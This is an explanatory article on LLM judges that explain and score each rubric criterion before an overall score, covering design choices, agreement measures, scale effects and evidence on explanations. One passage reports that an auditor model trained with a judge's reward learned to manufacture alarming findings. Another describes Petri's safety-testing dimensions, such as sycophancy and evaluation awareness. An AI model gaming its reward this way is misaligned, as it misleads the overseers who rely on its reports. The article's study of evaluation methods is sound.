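# LLM judges that explain each criterion score before giving an overall score: design, reliability and failure modes

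## How the procedure works, from rubric to overall score

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text, usually text that another model wrote. Developers use LLM judges for grading that a simple program cannot do. Code can check that a sum equals 42, but no comparable check exists for whether a summary is coherent or medical advice is safe to follow. Human readers can assess both, but they are slow and expensive, which limits how much they can read. In the simplest arrangement, the judge reads a response and returns a single number. In a more elaborate procedure, the judge explains and scores the response on each criterion in a list before giving an overall score. Most published judges follow only part of this procedure, which affects how the evidence about them should be weighed.

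The *judge* is the model that does the grading, either a general-purpose model given a prompt or a model trained for the task. The *rubric* is the list of criteria it applies, with a scale for each and sometimes weights. A *criterion score* is the judge's mark on one criterion, either yes/no or a number on a scale. The *explanation* is the visible text in which the judge justifies a score. It is also called a critique, a rationale or a justification. It differs from *hidden reasoning*, the text that some recent models generate before their visible answer. The *overall score* is the final mark, either calculated from the criterion scores with a formula or chosen by the judge.

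### One run, step by step

Suppose someone who takes blood-pressure tablets asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore back. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and can make several common blood-pressure drugs less effective, and combined with some of them it strains the kidneys. Two models reply. Answer A explains all of this correctly and lists the drugs concerned and the alternatives, but then gives the maximum daily dose without suggesting that the person speak to a pharmacist or doctor first. Answer B is shorter. It recommends paracetamol and talking to a pharmacist before taking any ibuprofen, but it treats all blood-pressure tablets as alike and gives little explanation for its advice.

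The rubric in this invented case has four criteria, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge grades each answer in a call of its own and might write the following:

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "Correct on blood pressure and on the kidneys." **5** | "Right in the main, but ignores differences between tablets." **4** |
| Safety | "Gives the maximum dose with no advice to ask a professional." **2** | "Sends the reader to a pharmacist first; lists no warning signs." **4** |
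| Completeness | "Covers the interaction, the reasons and the alternatives." **5** | "Barely explains why the combination is a problem." **3** |
| Clarity | "Short sections in plain words." **5** | "Readable, though the main advice comes last." **4** |

Arguably, A should also lose a point for completeness because of the missing advice. The judge counted the omission only under safety, but another judge with the same rubric might count it under both.

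Before writing any of this, the judge receives a prompt. In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) divide a judge prompt into four parts: a description of the rating task, the definition of the attribute with its rating criteria, the sample to be rated, and a closing sentence that asks for the rating. For answer A, these would be an instruction to grade a reply to a health question, the four criteria with their scales, the question and answer, and a request for explanations and scores in a set layout.

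Some prompts also include a reference answer, which can matter a great deal when a response might mislead the judge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested this on ten mathematics questions, presenting the answers in both orders. Under the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments. When it first solved the problem separately and then received its own solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20. GPT-4 could therefore solve some of the problems it had marked wrongly, though the sample is tiny and the model is from an older generation.

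*HonestLLM* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a project on getting models to admit what they cannot do while remaining useful, includes a published prompt that contains the whole procedure. Its data set consists of questions that a language model cannot properly answer on its own, such as a request for a live subscriber count. The judge scores each response from 1 to 10 on three criteria: how well it explains its own limitation, whether it offers a solution, and whether it gives the user guidance on what to do next. The judge also receives the question's category and a definition of that category. The prompt instructs the judge, "After you explain each dimension, include a score for that dimension." The judge must then "synthesize the evaluations of each dimension" into an overall score from 1 to 10. The prompt gives no formula for this step, but it ranks the explanation of the limitation as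 most important, followed by guidance and then the solution.

The last lines of the prompt require the judge to finish with a dictionary (a list of labelled values) that gives every score as a whole number, so that a program can find the label "Overall Score" and read the number beside it. For answer A on ibuprofen, the dictionary would contain the four criterion scores and the overall score the judge chose. The explanations stay in the log. Gao and colleagues ran the judge three times on each response and averaged the results.

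This final step, parsing, can go wrong. In one test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 produced output in the wrong format in 1.2% to 3.8% of cases, depending on the prompt, while GPT-4 made no such errors. Commercial tools leave part of the job to the user. NVIDIA's *Evaluate with LLM-as-a-Judge*, for example, describes a service that turns the judge's response into score values that the user defines. A judge may also refuse to grade, for example when the text under review is harmful. It makes sense to mark that score as missing or try again, because recording a zero would penalize the response for the judge's refusal.

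### Where the method comes from

Teachers and examiners marked essays criterion by criterion long before language models existed. Specialists in educational measurement distinguish *holistic* scoring, in which the marker gives one grade for the general impression, from *analytic* scoring, in which content, organisation and language each get a separate mark. Researchers studying automatic summaries adopted analytic scoring for their human raters. SummEval, a widely used data set, contains human ratings of each summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Once chatbots could follow instructions, researchers began giving them the raters' job. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (March 2023) was an early attempt that used separate instructions for aspects such as relevance.

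Two works of 2023 set the pattern, and each had only half of the present procedure. In *G-Eval*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) gave the model a task description and one criterion, had it write its own list of evaluation steps, and then had it fill in a form marked "scores ONLY". The result was a criterion score with no explanation. They also refined the number. A model choosing a score assigns a probability to each possible value, and Liu and colleagues took the average weighted by those probabilities:

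score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + … + p(5) × 5

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to the scores 2, 3 and 4, the result is the weighted average of the scores, 3.2, rather than the most likely score, 3. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so G-Eval sampled 20 answers and estimated the probabilities from how often each score appeared.

MT-Bench, the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, consists of 80 two-turn questions. GPT-4, acting as judge, explained its verdicts on the answers but did not score separate qualities. Zheng and colleagues listed as a limitation that accuracy, relevance and creativity were combined into a single metric, and they suggested separating them. Later work did so, some of it by training models specifically to judge. *FairJudge* (2026) names Prometheus and Auto-J, both from 2023, as examples of judges that take an explicit rubric as part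 of their input.

### The design choices

Anyone building a judge must first decide how many responses to show it at a time. In *single-answer grading* the judge scores one response, while in *pairwise comparison* it picks the better of two or declares a tie. Commey (2026) observes in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* that human raters often agree more on pairs than on absolute scores, because the task is simpler. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so 6 models make 15 pairs for every question and 50 models make 1,225. The order of the two answers can also change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave judges two deliberately similar answers and then swapped them, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in fewer than 24%. Their remedy was to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer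 won twice. Single-answer grading avoids both problems, but it blurs small differences between responses, and its scores drift when the judge model changes.

A rubric can score every criterion on a graded scale, as in the ibuprofen case, or break a criterion into yes/no questions. On the question "Does the answer advise the reader to consult a pharmacist or doctor?", answer A would fail and answer B would pass. A single rubric can also mix the two formats. AWS's *Rubric Based Judge*, for example, describes a product that scores each criterion either true/false or from 1 to 5.

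A language model generates text from left to right, so an explanation can influence the score only if it comes first. Chiang and Lee call explaining first "analyze-rate" and scoring first "rate-explain", and in their tests with ChatGPT both did at least as well as asking for a score alone. Gao and colleagues put the explanation first. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) includes a prompt with the opposite order, in which the judge has to output one line with a score for each of two assistants before it explains anything. That prompt lists criteria such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, but each assistant receives a single score rather than one per criterion.

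*Joint scoring* uses one call to the judge to score an answer on all the criteria, while *separate scoring* uses one call per criterion. Scoring two answers on four criteria therefore takes two joint calls or eight separate ones. In a joint call, the judge's earlier scores are in its context when it writes later ones, so a harsh safety score may influence the clarity score. Separate calls prevent this, but the judge must process the question and answer again for each criterion.

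The overall score comes last. It can come from a formula or from the judge's own weighing of the criteria, and this choice can decide which answer wins. A plain average puts answer A ahead, 4.25 to 3.75, but a judge told to put safety first could well prefer B.

The published examples combine these choices in quite different ways, even though papers tend to describe all of them as "LLM-as-a-judge":

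| Judge | Input to one call | Criterion scores | Explanation | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval, Liu and colleagues | one response, one criterion | yes | none | none |
| MT-Bench single-answer grading, Zheng and colleagues | one response | none | yes | judge chooses, 1–10 |
| *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* | two responses | none | after the scores | judge chooses, 1–10 |
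| HonestLLM score setting, Gao and colleagues | one response, all criteria | 1–10 | before each score | judge chooses, 1–10 |

A finding about one row may not hold for another. For example, an experiment showing that G-Eval's scores track human ratings is not evidence about explanations, because the judge didn't write any.

### Present uses

Benchmarking is still the most familiar use. A developer runs a model on a fixed set of open-ended questions, has a judge grade the answers, and compares the average scores with those of other models. The rubric may be the same for every question or change with each one. The AWS judge writes and weights its own criteria for every prompt, so the developer does not have to write rubrics, but the grading standard varies between questions.

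Researchers also use judges' scores to train models. Gao and colleagues used an overall score for honesty and helpfulness to pick pairs of better and worse responses, then trained a model on those pairs. Reinforcement learning uses the score more directly, as a reward, so training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a model for conversations that a judge rated as concerning, and the model learned to manufacture alarming findings.

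The model in that experiment was an *auditor*, and its reward derived from Petri, currently the best-documented example of a judge in safety testing. Petri is an open-source tool that uses three models: an auditor that invents a scenario and conducts a conversation, a target, which is the model under test, and a judge that reads the transcript and scores it. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models are inclined to sabotage AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, and version 3.0 was released at the same time (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Meridian Labs has since issued updates up to at least version 3.0.9. After one of these updates, if the judge declines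 to score a transcript, Petri keeps the transcript and records an empty value, where previously the run crashed.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists 38 built-in dimensions in the current rubric, including unprompted sycophancy and awareness of being under evaluation. Users can select from them or write their own. The judge scores each dimension from 1 to 10. A high score indicates a problem on most dimensions, but good behavior on a few, such as "admirable". According to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, the judge justifies every score above 1 and ties each claim in the justification to a numbered message in the transcript, so readers can check it. The judge doesn't justify scores of 1, which makes a missed problem harder to trace than a false alarm. It writes a prose summary instead of giving an overall score.

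Some of Petri's dimensions grade the audit itself. Meridian Labs advises users to check these first, because the target's scores are noise if the auditor failed to set up a coherent scenario. It also advises them to keep the rubric unchanged between runs and to trust the differences in scores more than the absolute numbers. For dimensions that users write themselves, Safety Research's *Scorer*, the older documentation, recommends reading a sample of transcripts by hand, because a judge may interpret a criterion differently from the person who wrote it.

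### How researchers compare a judge with human raters

That kind of checking needs a measure of agreement, and the literature mainly uses two. For graded scores, the usual choice is *correlation*, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Pearson's *r* measures how close a plot of the judge's scores against the human's comes to a straight line. Spearman's *ρ* does the same with ranks instead of scores. Kendall's *τ*, in its basic form, is the share of response pairs that the two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

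None of the three correlations changes when one rater's scores are all higher than the other's by the same amount. If a human gives four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1, even though the two never give the same score. Liu and colleagues reported an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings of summaries for G-Eval with GPT-4, against 0.474 for the best earlier method in their comparison. Tied scores also make correlations harder to interpret. When Liu and colleagues dropped the probability weighting and kept whole-number scores, many summaries tied and Kendall's *τ* rose from 0.418 to 0.446, but they warn against reading this as an improvement.

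For yes/no scores the simplest figure is *raw agreement*, the share of items on which both raters give the same verdict. Its weakness shows when one verdict is much more common than the other. Take 100 yes/no items that a human and a judge have both marked:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Human fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

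They agree on 85 items, so raw agreement is 85%. But the human passes 90% of items and the judge 85%, and two raters who handed out passes at those rates without looking at the answers would agree often. Both would pass an item with probability 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 and both would fail it with probability 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, which makes 0.78 in all. *Cohen's kappa* is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most that was possible beyond chance:

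κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa of 0.32 fits the table, where the judge also failed five of the ten items that the human failed. A judge that passed every item would have a raw agreement of 90% and a kappa of 0.

Kappa also depends on how common passes are. Suppose the raters disagree on the same 15 items as before, but now both pass 45 and both fail 40. Raw agreement is still 85%, but chance agreement drops to 50% and kappa rises to 0.70. Kappas from data sets with very different pass rates are therefore hard to compare, and having the full table helps.

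The same caution applies to the best-known figure from MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, and that the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Both figures exclude ties, so random guessing would score 50%. When ties were included, and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers were counted as ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 66% of first-turn votes, and the experts agreed with one another on 63%. Random guessing would then score 33%. By either measure, GPT-4 agrees with an expert about as often as another expert does, but the experts disagree with one another on more than a third of first-turn votes when ties are included.

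## Wording a criterion and choosing its scale

Two raters can agree on every fact about an answer and still score it differently if the rubric doesn't define its terms. The safety criterion in the ibuprofen example has only a name and a scale from 1 to 5. One judge could take "safety" to mean that the answer contains no dangerous advice, while another could also expect it to send the reader to a professional or list warning signs. For every judge to read a criterion the same way, the rubric has to replace the name of a quality with something a judge can look for in the text.

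### What a usable criterion specifies

A criterion is easiest to apply when it contains one requirement. "Sends the reader to a pharmacist and lists warning signs" contains two, and answer B meets only the first. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt in which a criterion with several parts counts as met only if the response meets all of them. The prompt makes an exception for lists that follow "such as", "for example" or "including". If a criterion asks for the side effects of iron tablets, "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation", a response that mentions only cramps still passes.

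A rubric needs a rule for partial fulfilment because people and models seem to treat it differently. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three LLM judges were stricter than human experts about whether research plans met rubric items. When the experts marked an item as unmet, the judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time, so most of the disagreement was over items the experts had accepted. According to the paper, the judges and experts probably interpreted partial fulfilment differently.

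A rubric can also state how much evidence the judge needs. Zhang and colleagues wrote a strict instruction, which tells the judge to count only what is directly observable in the response, and a lenient one, which also lets the judge count what the response as a whole reasonably supports. Suppose an answer on ibuprofen ends with "check with someone who knows your medical history". The judge could count this as advice to see a pharmacist or doctor under the lenient instruction, but probably not under the strict one.

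A judge can also get the answer backwards when a criterion describes a fault. If the criterion is "is overly verbose", a good response should get a "no", but the judge may answer "yes" because the response is good overall. Zhang and colleagues include two worked examples in their prompt to prevent this. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source grading tool of the same name that lets the judge answer "cannot assess" when a criterion doesn't apply to a response. The developer decides in advance whether such a criterion is left out of the total or receives zero, partial credit or a fail.

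Graded examples also improved accuracy modestly in one test. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini-3-Flash on 819 yes/no decisions about students' chemistry answers. Adding five graded examples raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, which corrected 54 decisions but turned 32 correct ones wrong. They balanced the examples between passes and fails because seeing mostly passes may bias a judge toward passing answers. Clearer wording doesn't always improve scores. Han and Kim (2026) found in *Agreement Without Alignment* that rewriting disputed clauses could bring judges' scores closer to one another without bringing them closer to people's scores.

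### Rewriting the safety criterion

Here is one way to make the safety criterion for the ibuprofen question usable:

| Score | What the answer does |
|---|---|
| 5 | Tells the reader to ask a pharmacist or doctor before taking ibuprofen, and names at least one warning sign, such as passing much less urine than usual |
| 4 | Tells the reader to ask first, but names no warning sign |
| 3 | Mentions professional advice only in general terms, such as "if in doubt, ask your doctor" |
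| 2 | Does not mention professional advice |
| 1 | Says or implies that ibuprofen is safe with any blood-pressure tablet |

Two rules complete the criterion. An answer that fits the description for 1 gets a 1, whatever else it contains. If an answer, such as answer A, doesn't advise seeing a professional, the judge penalizes it under this criterion and not under completeness.

Answer A still gets a 2 and answer B a 4, but the scores now depend much less on what a judge takes "safety" to mean. To write the more specific version, the author had to make decisions that the vague one left open. For example, an answer that lists every warning sign but never mentions a pharmacist gets only a 2, and a doctor might reasonably object.

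The new criterion also can't be used for any other question. Criteria this specific take a lot of work to write. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 2,593 of them for 101 research questions. Three people worked on each question and its rubric, and the whole benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of work. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, with negative weights for faults. Sharma and colleagues gave weights of 4 or 5, positive or negative, to the criteria they considered mandatory.

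The author could also split the same content into two yes/no criteria. One would be the earlier question about consulting a pharmacist or doctor, and the other would ask about warning signs, which both answers would fail. The author then wouldn't have to rank the two requirements on one scale. But the judge would have to pass or fail "if in doubt, ask your doctor", with no score in between.

### Yes/no verdicts or graded scores

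In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared true/false scores with scores from 0 to 10 by using them to train small models (Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B). The questions were medical and scientific, each with its own list of weighted criteria. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and a judge scored every criterion in a separate call. The reward combined these scores using the criteria's weights. The training method, GRPO, compares the rewards within each group of eight responses and makes the model more likely to write responses like the better ones.

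The judges were the small Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. Each policy was trained with each judge on medicine and on science, and GPT-OSS-120B then graded the trained policies on two test sets per subject. This gives 16 comparisons between true/false verdicts and ratings.

Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons. They won seven of eight with GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger judge, but only three of eight with the smaller one. Most of the differences were small. The largest with GPT-OSS-20B was on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, where Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.589 after training on ratings and 0.557 after training on true/false verdicts. If the formats were equally good, ratings would win at least 10 of 16 comparisons by chance about 23% of the time, even if the comparisons were independent, which they aren't because each trained policy appears in two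 of them. The result with GPT-OSS-20B is more convincing, although that judge is from the same model family as the final grader.

Fewer ties could explain an advantage for 0-to-10 ratings over true/false scoring. Four equally weighted true/false criteria allow only five different totals, whereas four ratings from 0 to 10 allow 41. When all eight responses to a question get the same reward, GRPO has nothing to compare, so the policy learns nothing from that question. Under true/false scoring, 26% to 38% of response pairs tied, depending on the setting, and 3% to 8% of groups had the same reward for every response. Ratings made tied pairs less common in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and made groups with identical rewards less common in seven.

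The ratings were not consistently more accurate than true/false scores. To measure accuracy, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 judge the same responses. They used the three models' majority verdict as the correct answer for true/false scoring and their average score as the correct answer for ratings. No human graded the responses, so "accurate" here means close to the stronger models' judgments. By this measure, using ratings mostly improved the small judge's accuracy but made GPT-OSS-20B less accurate in all four of its settings, even though training on GPT-OSS-20B's ratings usually produced better policies.

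These accuracy figures are hard to compare across formats because a rating that is one point off still gets 90% credit, while a wrong true/false verdict gets none. The true/false prompt also lists the explanation before the verdict, while the rating prompt lists the score before the explanation, so part of the difference in training could come from the order of the output.

The evidence tends to favour fewer options when the aim is to match human verdicts. Sharma and colleagues found that their judges agreed with people about 20 percentage points more often on yes/no verdicts than on a three-level scale with partial credit, partly because a third option adds ways to disagree. Rao and Callison-Burch tested graded scores on CHARM-100, a set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference labels, and most of the errors were by one step. On the four graded criteria, Gemini-3-Flash matched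 the reference exactly in 38% to 58% of cases and came within one step in 85% to 93%.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three grading scales and found that judges agreed with people most on 0–5 and least on 0–10, though the pattern varied between benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues used the 0–10 scale for training. A fine scale can therefore help separate eight similar responses and still be a poor choice for reporting how good each one is.

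### RULERS: fixing the interpretation in advance

A judge has to interpret a rubric afresh with every response, however carefully it is worded. RULERS, a method from January 2026, moves most of that interpretation to a single step at the start. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) illustrate it with a school essay that urges readers to join the Seagoing Cowboys, a programme that took people overseas to help after the Second World War. The official rubric gives one mark from 1 to 6, and a 4 stands for "adequate mastery", which leaves much to the marker's judgement.

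First, a language model converts the rubric into a specification. For the essays, this consists of four traits (position, evidence, organization and language), descriptions of the score levels, and 20 checklist items such as "Orders reasons in a coherent progression." The judge must supply a specified kind of evidence for each item. The software stores the specification with a digital fingerprint and uses it unchanged for every essay in a batch. Converting the rubric again might produce a different checklist.

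In the second step, the judge marks each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and cites evidence from the numbered sentences and paragraphs of the essay. For spelling and grammar, it gave this essay a 1 and quoted "oppurtunity of a lifetime". A program then checks that the quotation occurs in the sentence cited. This catches invented quotations but doesn't show whether a genuine quotation justifies the mark.

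The marks for a trait add up to a share of the possible points, which the software places on the scale and rounds:

trait score = lowest mark + share of points × (highest mark − lowest mark)

If a trait has five items marked 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the essay earns 6 of 10 points and its trait score is 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.

The third step maps these results to the human scale, using 200 texts that people have scored. A regression first combines the trait scores with other signals, including the judge's confidence. The software then matches the distribution of the model's scores to that of the human scores, so a text in the middle of the model's range gets a mark from the middle of the human range. The example essay had trait scores of 4, 4, 3 and 3, and RULERS gave it a final score of 4, as did the human marker.

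Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa. This is a version of Cohen's kappa for graded scores in which being two points off counts four times as much as being one point off. They also gave the simplest alternative, asking the judge directly for one score, the same kind of calibration on 200 texts. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the results were:

| Task | Direct score | Direct score, calibrated | RULERS |
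|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Text written from structured data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

RULERS beat all four rival methods in 14 of the 16 combinations of four judge models and four tasks. The two exceptions were summaries judged by Llama models. But the rivals in that comparison were not calibrated, and the table shows that calibration alone accounts for between a third and just over half of the gain over direct scoring. For summaries, the advantage also depends on having enough human scores. With 100 instead of 200, calibrated direct scoring did better than RULERS, 0.37 to 0.34.

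Some of the remaining advantage on the essays may come from their length rather than from the checklist. The regression includes text length as a signal, and people tend to give longer essays higher marks. The calibrated direct score had no such signal.

Hong and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn. Kappa fell by 0.02 to 0.07, depending on the task, without the fixed specification, and by 0.02 to 0.05 without the evidence requirement. Several of these drops are no larger than the statistical uncertainty. Requiring evidence may do more to help a person check a score than to improve the score. The full method used about 4,800 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per argumentative essay, against 1,400 for a direct score.

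### What the numbers do to the score

Swapping the numbers on a scale, so that 1 means excellent and 5 means very poor, should in principle change only the digit the judge writes. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven judges on five benchmarks. The judges scored one criterion at a time and wrote their reasoning before the score, so this experiment is closer than most to the procedure described here.

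Each judge scored every response three times: with the normal scale, with the reversed scale, and with the normal scale again. On a five-point scale, subtracting a reversed score from 6 turns it back into a normal one. The repeat matters because judges don't always reproduce their own scores, even with the randomness of their output set to zero. Kim and colleagues therefore calculated

reversal effect = agreement between the two normal runs − agreement between normal and reversed runs

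On news summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when it scored again on the normal scale and 80.8% of the time when the scale was reversed, so reversing the scale had an effect of 16.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4 gave the same score in both directions at a similar rate, 81.9%, but it matched its own scores only 86.2% of the time on the normal scale, so the effect was about 4 points. The effect was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark and above 2 points in 30. It reached 33 points for Gemma-4-31B on MT-Bench, where the ten-point scale makes exact matches less likely.

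The wording of the criterion also seems to matter here. For six of the seven judges, reversal affected scores for consistency with the source less than scores for coherence and relevance. A judge can check a summary's consistency line by line, and Kim and colleagues hypothesize that criteria are more robust when there is something external to check against. Safety was among the most affected criteria, even though one of the benchmarks defined it fairly explicitly.

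They also tried averaging a normal and a reversed score. Agreement with human ratings rose in 13 of 14 cases compared with a single normal score. Most of this benefit apparently comes from scoring twice, since in a further 20 comparisons the mixed average never clearly beat both the average of two normal scores and the average of two reversed ones. A simpler precaution is to make higher numbers always mean better. Petri's rubric mixes the two directions, but nobody in this study tested such a mixture.

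The choice of end points also affects scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, an overlapping team, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), had GPT-5-mini grade the same responses on thirteen numerical ranges, from 0–5 to unusual ones such as 0.74–1.48, and converted all the scores to a 0–100 scale. The prompt asked for a number without an explanation and did not describe the scale points. Compared with the 0–5 scale, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20.

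The worst results came from ranges that end just above a familiar number. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge gave a score of 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, apparently because it treated 7 as the top mark. But 7.0 on this scale converts to only 80 out of 100. As a result, 81.5% of scores differed by more than 10 points from those given on a 0–100 scale, compared with 16.0% for the range from 6 to 7.

Even switching between two common scales can change the scores. When Kim and colleagues replaced a 0–5 scale with a 0–10 scale, the average score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, fell from 97.4 to 93.3. On a test of instruction following, one score in five changed by more than 10 points.

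Telling the judge what the ends of the scale mean reduced the problem. When the judge was told to give a perfect answer the maximum and a completely wrong one the minimum on the 6.2–7.2 range, the share of mathematics scores that moved by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because a perfect open-ended reply is harder to recognize than a perfect solution to an equation.

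These shifts matter most when absolute scores are used, as in a rule that a model must average 95 before release. They matter less for comparisons on a single scale. When Kim and colleagues ranked eight models on two of the benchmarks, the order was the same on all six ranges they tried. In the other study, however, reversing the scale changed which model came first on one benchmark for two of the seven judges.

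## Whether writing an explanation makes the score more accurate

The usual argument for making a judge explain its score first is that a language model writes from left to right, so the explanation can influence the score. For example, if the judge writes that answer A "gives the maximum dose with no advice to ask a professional", that sentence is in its context when it chooses the safety score, and makes a low score more likely. If the judge writes the score first, the explanation can only justify that choice.

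Several experiments have compared judges that give only a score, explain before scoring, or explain after scoring. The results have more often contradicted than matched what we would expect if the mechanism above were the only way an explanation affected accuracy. In that case, an explanation would help only when it came before the score. A judge that explained afterwards would be exactly as accurate as one that gave only a score, because both would score from the prompt alone.

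### The puzzle in the 2023 results

Chiang and Lee tested the three formats with GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, on the news summaries in SummEval. They sampled 20 outputs for each summary, averaged the scores, and calculated the correlation (Pearson's *r*) with human ratings:

| Quality | Score only | Score, then explanation | Explanation, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.344 | 0.557 | 0.635 |
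| Consistency | 0.328 | 0.473 | 0.537 |
| Fluency | 0.361 | 0.451 | 0.479 |
| Relevance | 0.353 | 0.509 | 0.444 |

Explaining before scoring beat a bare score on every quality, as the argument predicts. The result in the middle column is harder to account for, because there the model wrote its explanation after choosing the score. The correlation for coherence still rose from 0.344 to 0.557, so nearly three quarters of the total gain on coherence did not depend on the text of an explanation.

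The prompt must have made the difference. Chiang and Lee guess that a model told to explain its score tends to pick one that is easy to explain, and that scores close to the human ones are easier to explain. They didn't test this, and another of their results suggests that it is at most part of the answer. In a fourth format, they dropped the instruction to give only a score and asked how coherent the summary was. The model still mostly replied with a single number, but the correlation rose to 0.46. So more than half of the puzzling gain appeared under a prompt that didn't ask for an explanation.

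Chiang and Lee found that neither order, explaining first or scoring first, was clearly better, and suggested averaging the scores from both. Explaining first gave the higher Pearson correlation on three of the four qualities above, and on all four in a second data set, of chatbot replies. But the published Kendall's *τ* values for the second data set are identical for the two orders on every quality, which looks like a copying error.

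Bare scores were also more sensitive to the randomness of the model's output. When Chiang and Lee reduced that randomness, G-Eval's score-only prompt lost much of its correlation with human ratings, while the correlations for the two formats with explanations barely changed. The bare scores may have depended on variation among the 20 samples, because averaging 20 identical 4s gives no more information than a single 4.

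### Using the probabilities of all the scores

A judge that writes "4" may have been almost certain of it, or nearly as likely to write 5. The probabilities of the possible scores show which. Here are two invented responses:

| | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most likely score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.35 |
| Second response | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.65 |

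In the text of the judgment, the two responses tie. The mean of the score distribution, which G-Eval used in 2023, puts the first response ahead by 0.7. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that keeping only the most likely score discards the rest of the distribution, so different assessments end up as the same number.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean of a judge's distribution over possible judgments with its most likely judgment. They gave GPT-4o and three small open models pairs of responses from MT-Bench and RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected response. In the simplest setting, the judge scored each response separately from 1 to 9, earning a point if the preferred response got the higher score and half a point for a tie. In two other settings, the judge saw both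 responses together and either scored each one or named the better one. Across all judges, settings and subsets of the data, with and without explanations, the mean was more accurate than the most likely judgment in 92 of 120 cases.

Most of this advantage comes from breaking ties. Without explanations, GPT-4o gave the same most likely score to both responses in 17% of the RewardBench pairs. On those pairs, the mean favoured the right response 72% of the time, whereas a tie counts as half a correct answer. This accounts for about 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points gained in accuracy. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of judges' score distributions, also found that using the probabilities usually works better than using only the score the judge writes.

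The mean also changes the verdict on explanations. In the two settings where the judge gave scores, prompts without an explanation did better in 30 of 40 cases when Wang and colleagues used the mean. These are the RewardBench accuracies for separately scored responses, in per cent:

| Judge | Most likely score, with explanation | Most likely score, without | Mean, with explanation | Mean, without |
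|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Leaving out the explanation and taking the mean was the best combination for all four judges. The benefit was large for the small models, but for GPT-4o it was 0.6 points over the mean with an explanation, and on MT-Bench the explanation did better by 0.4 points. The small models therefore account for much of the count of 30 in 40. When GPT-4o scored responses separately, it did better without an explanation in only two of five cases. For users who can read only GPT-4o's text output, the explanation raised accuracy by about a point.

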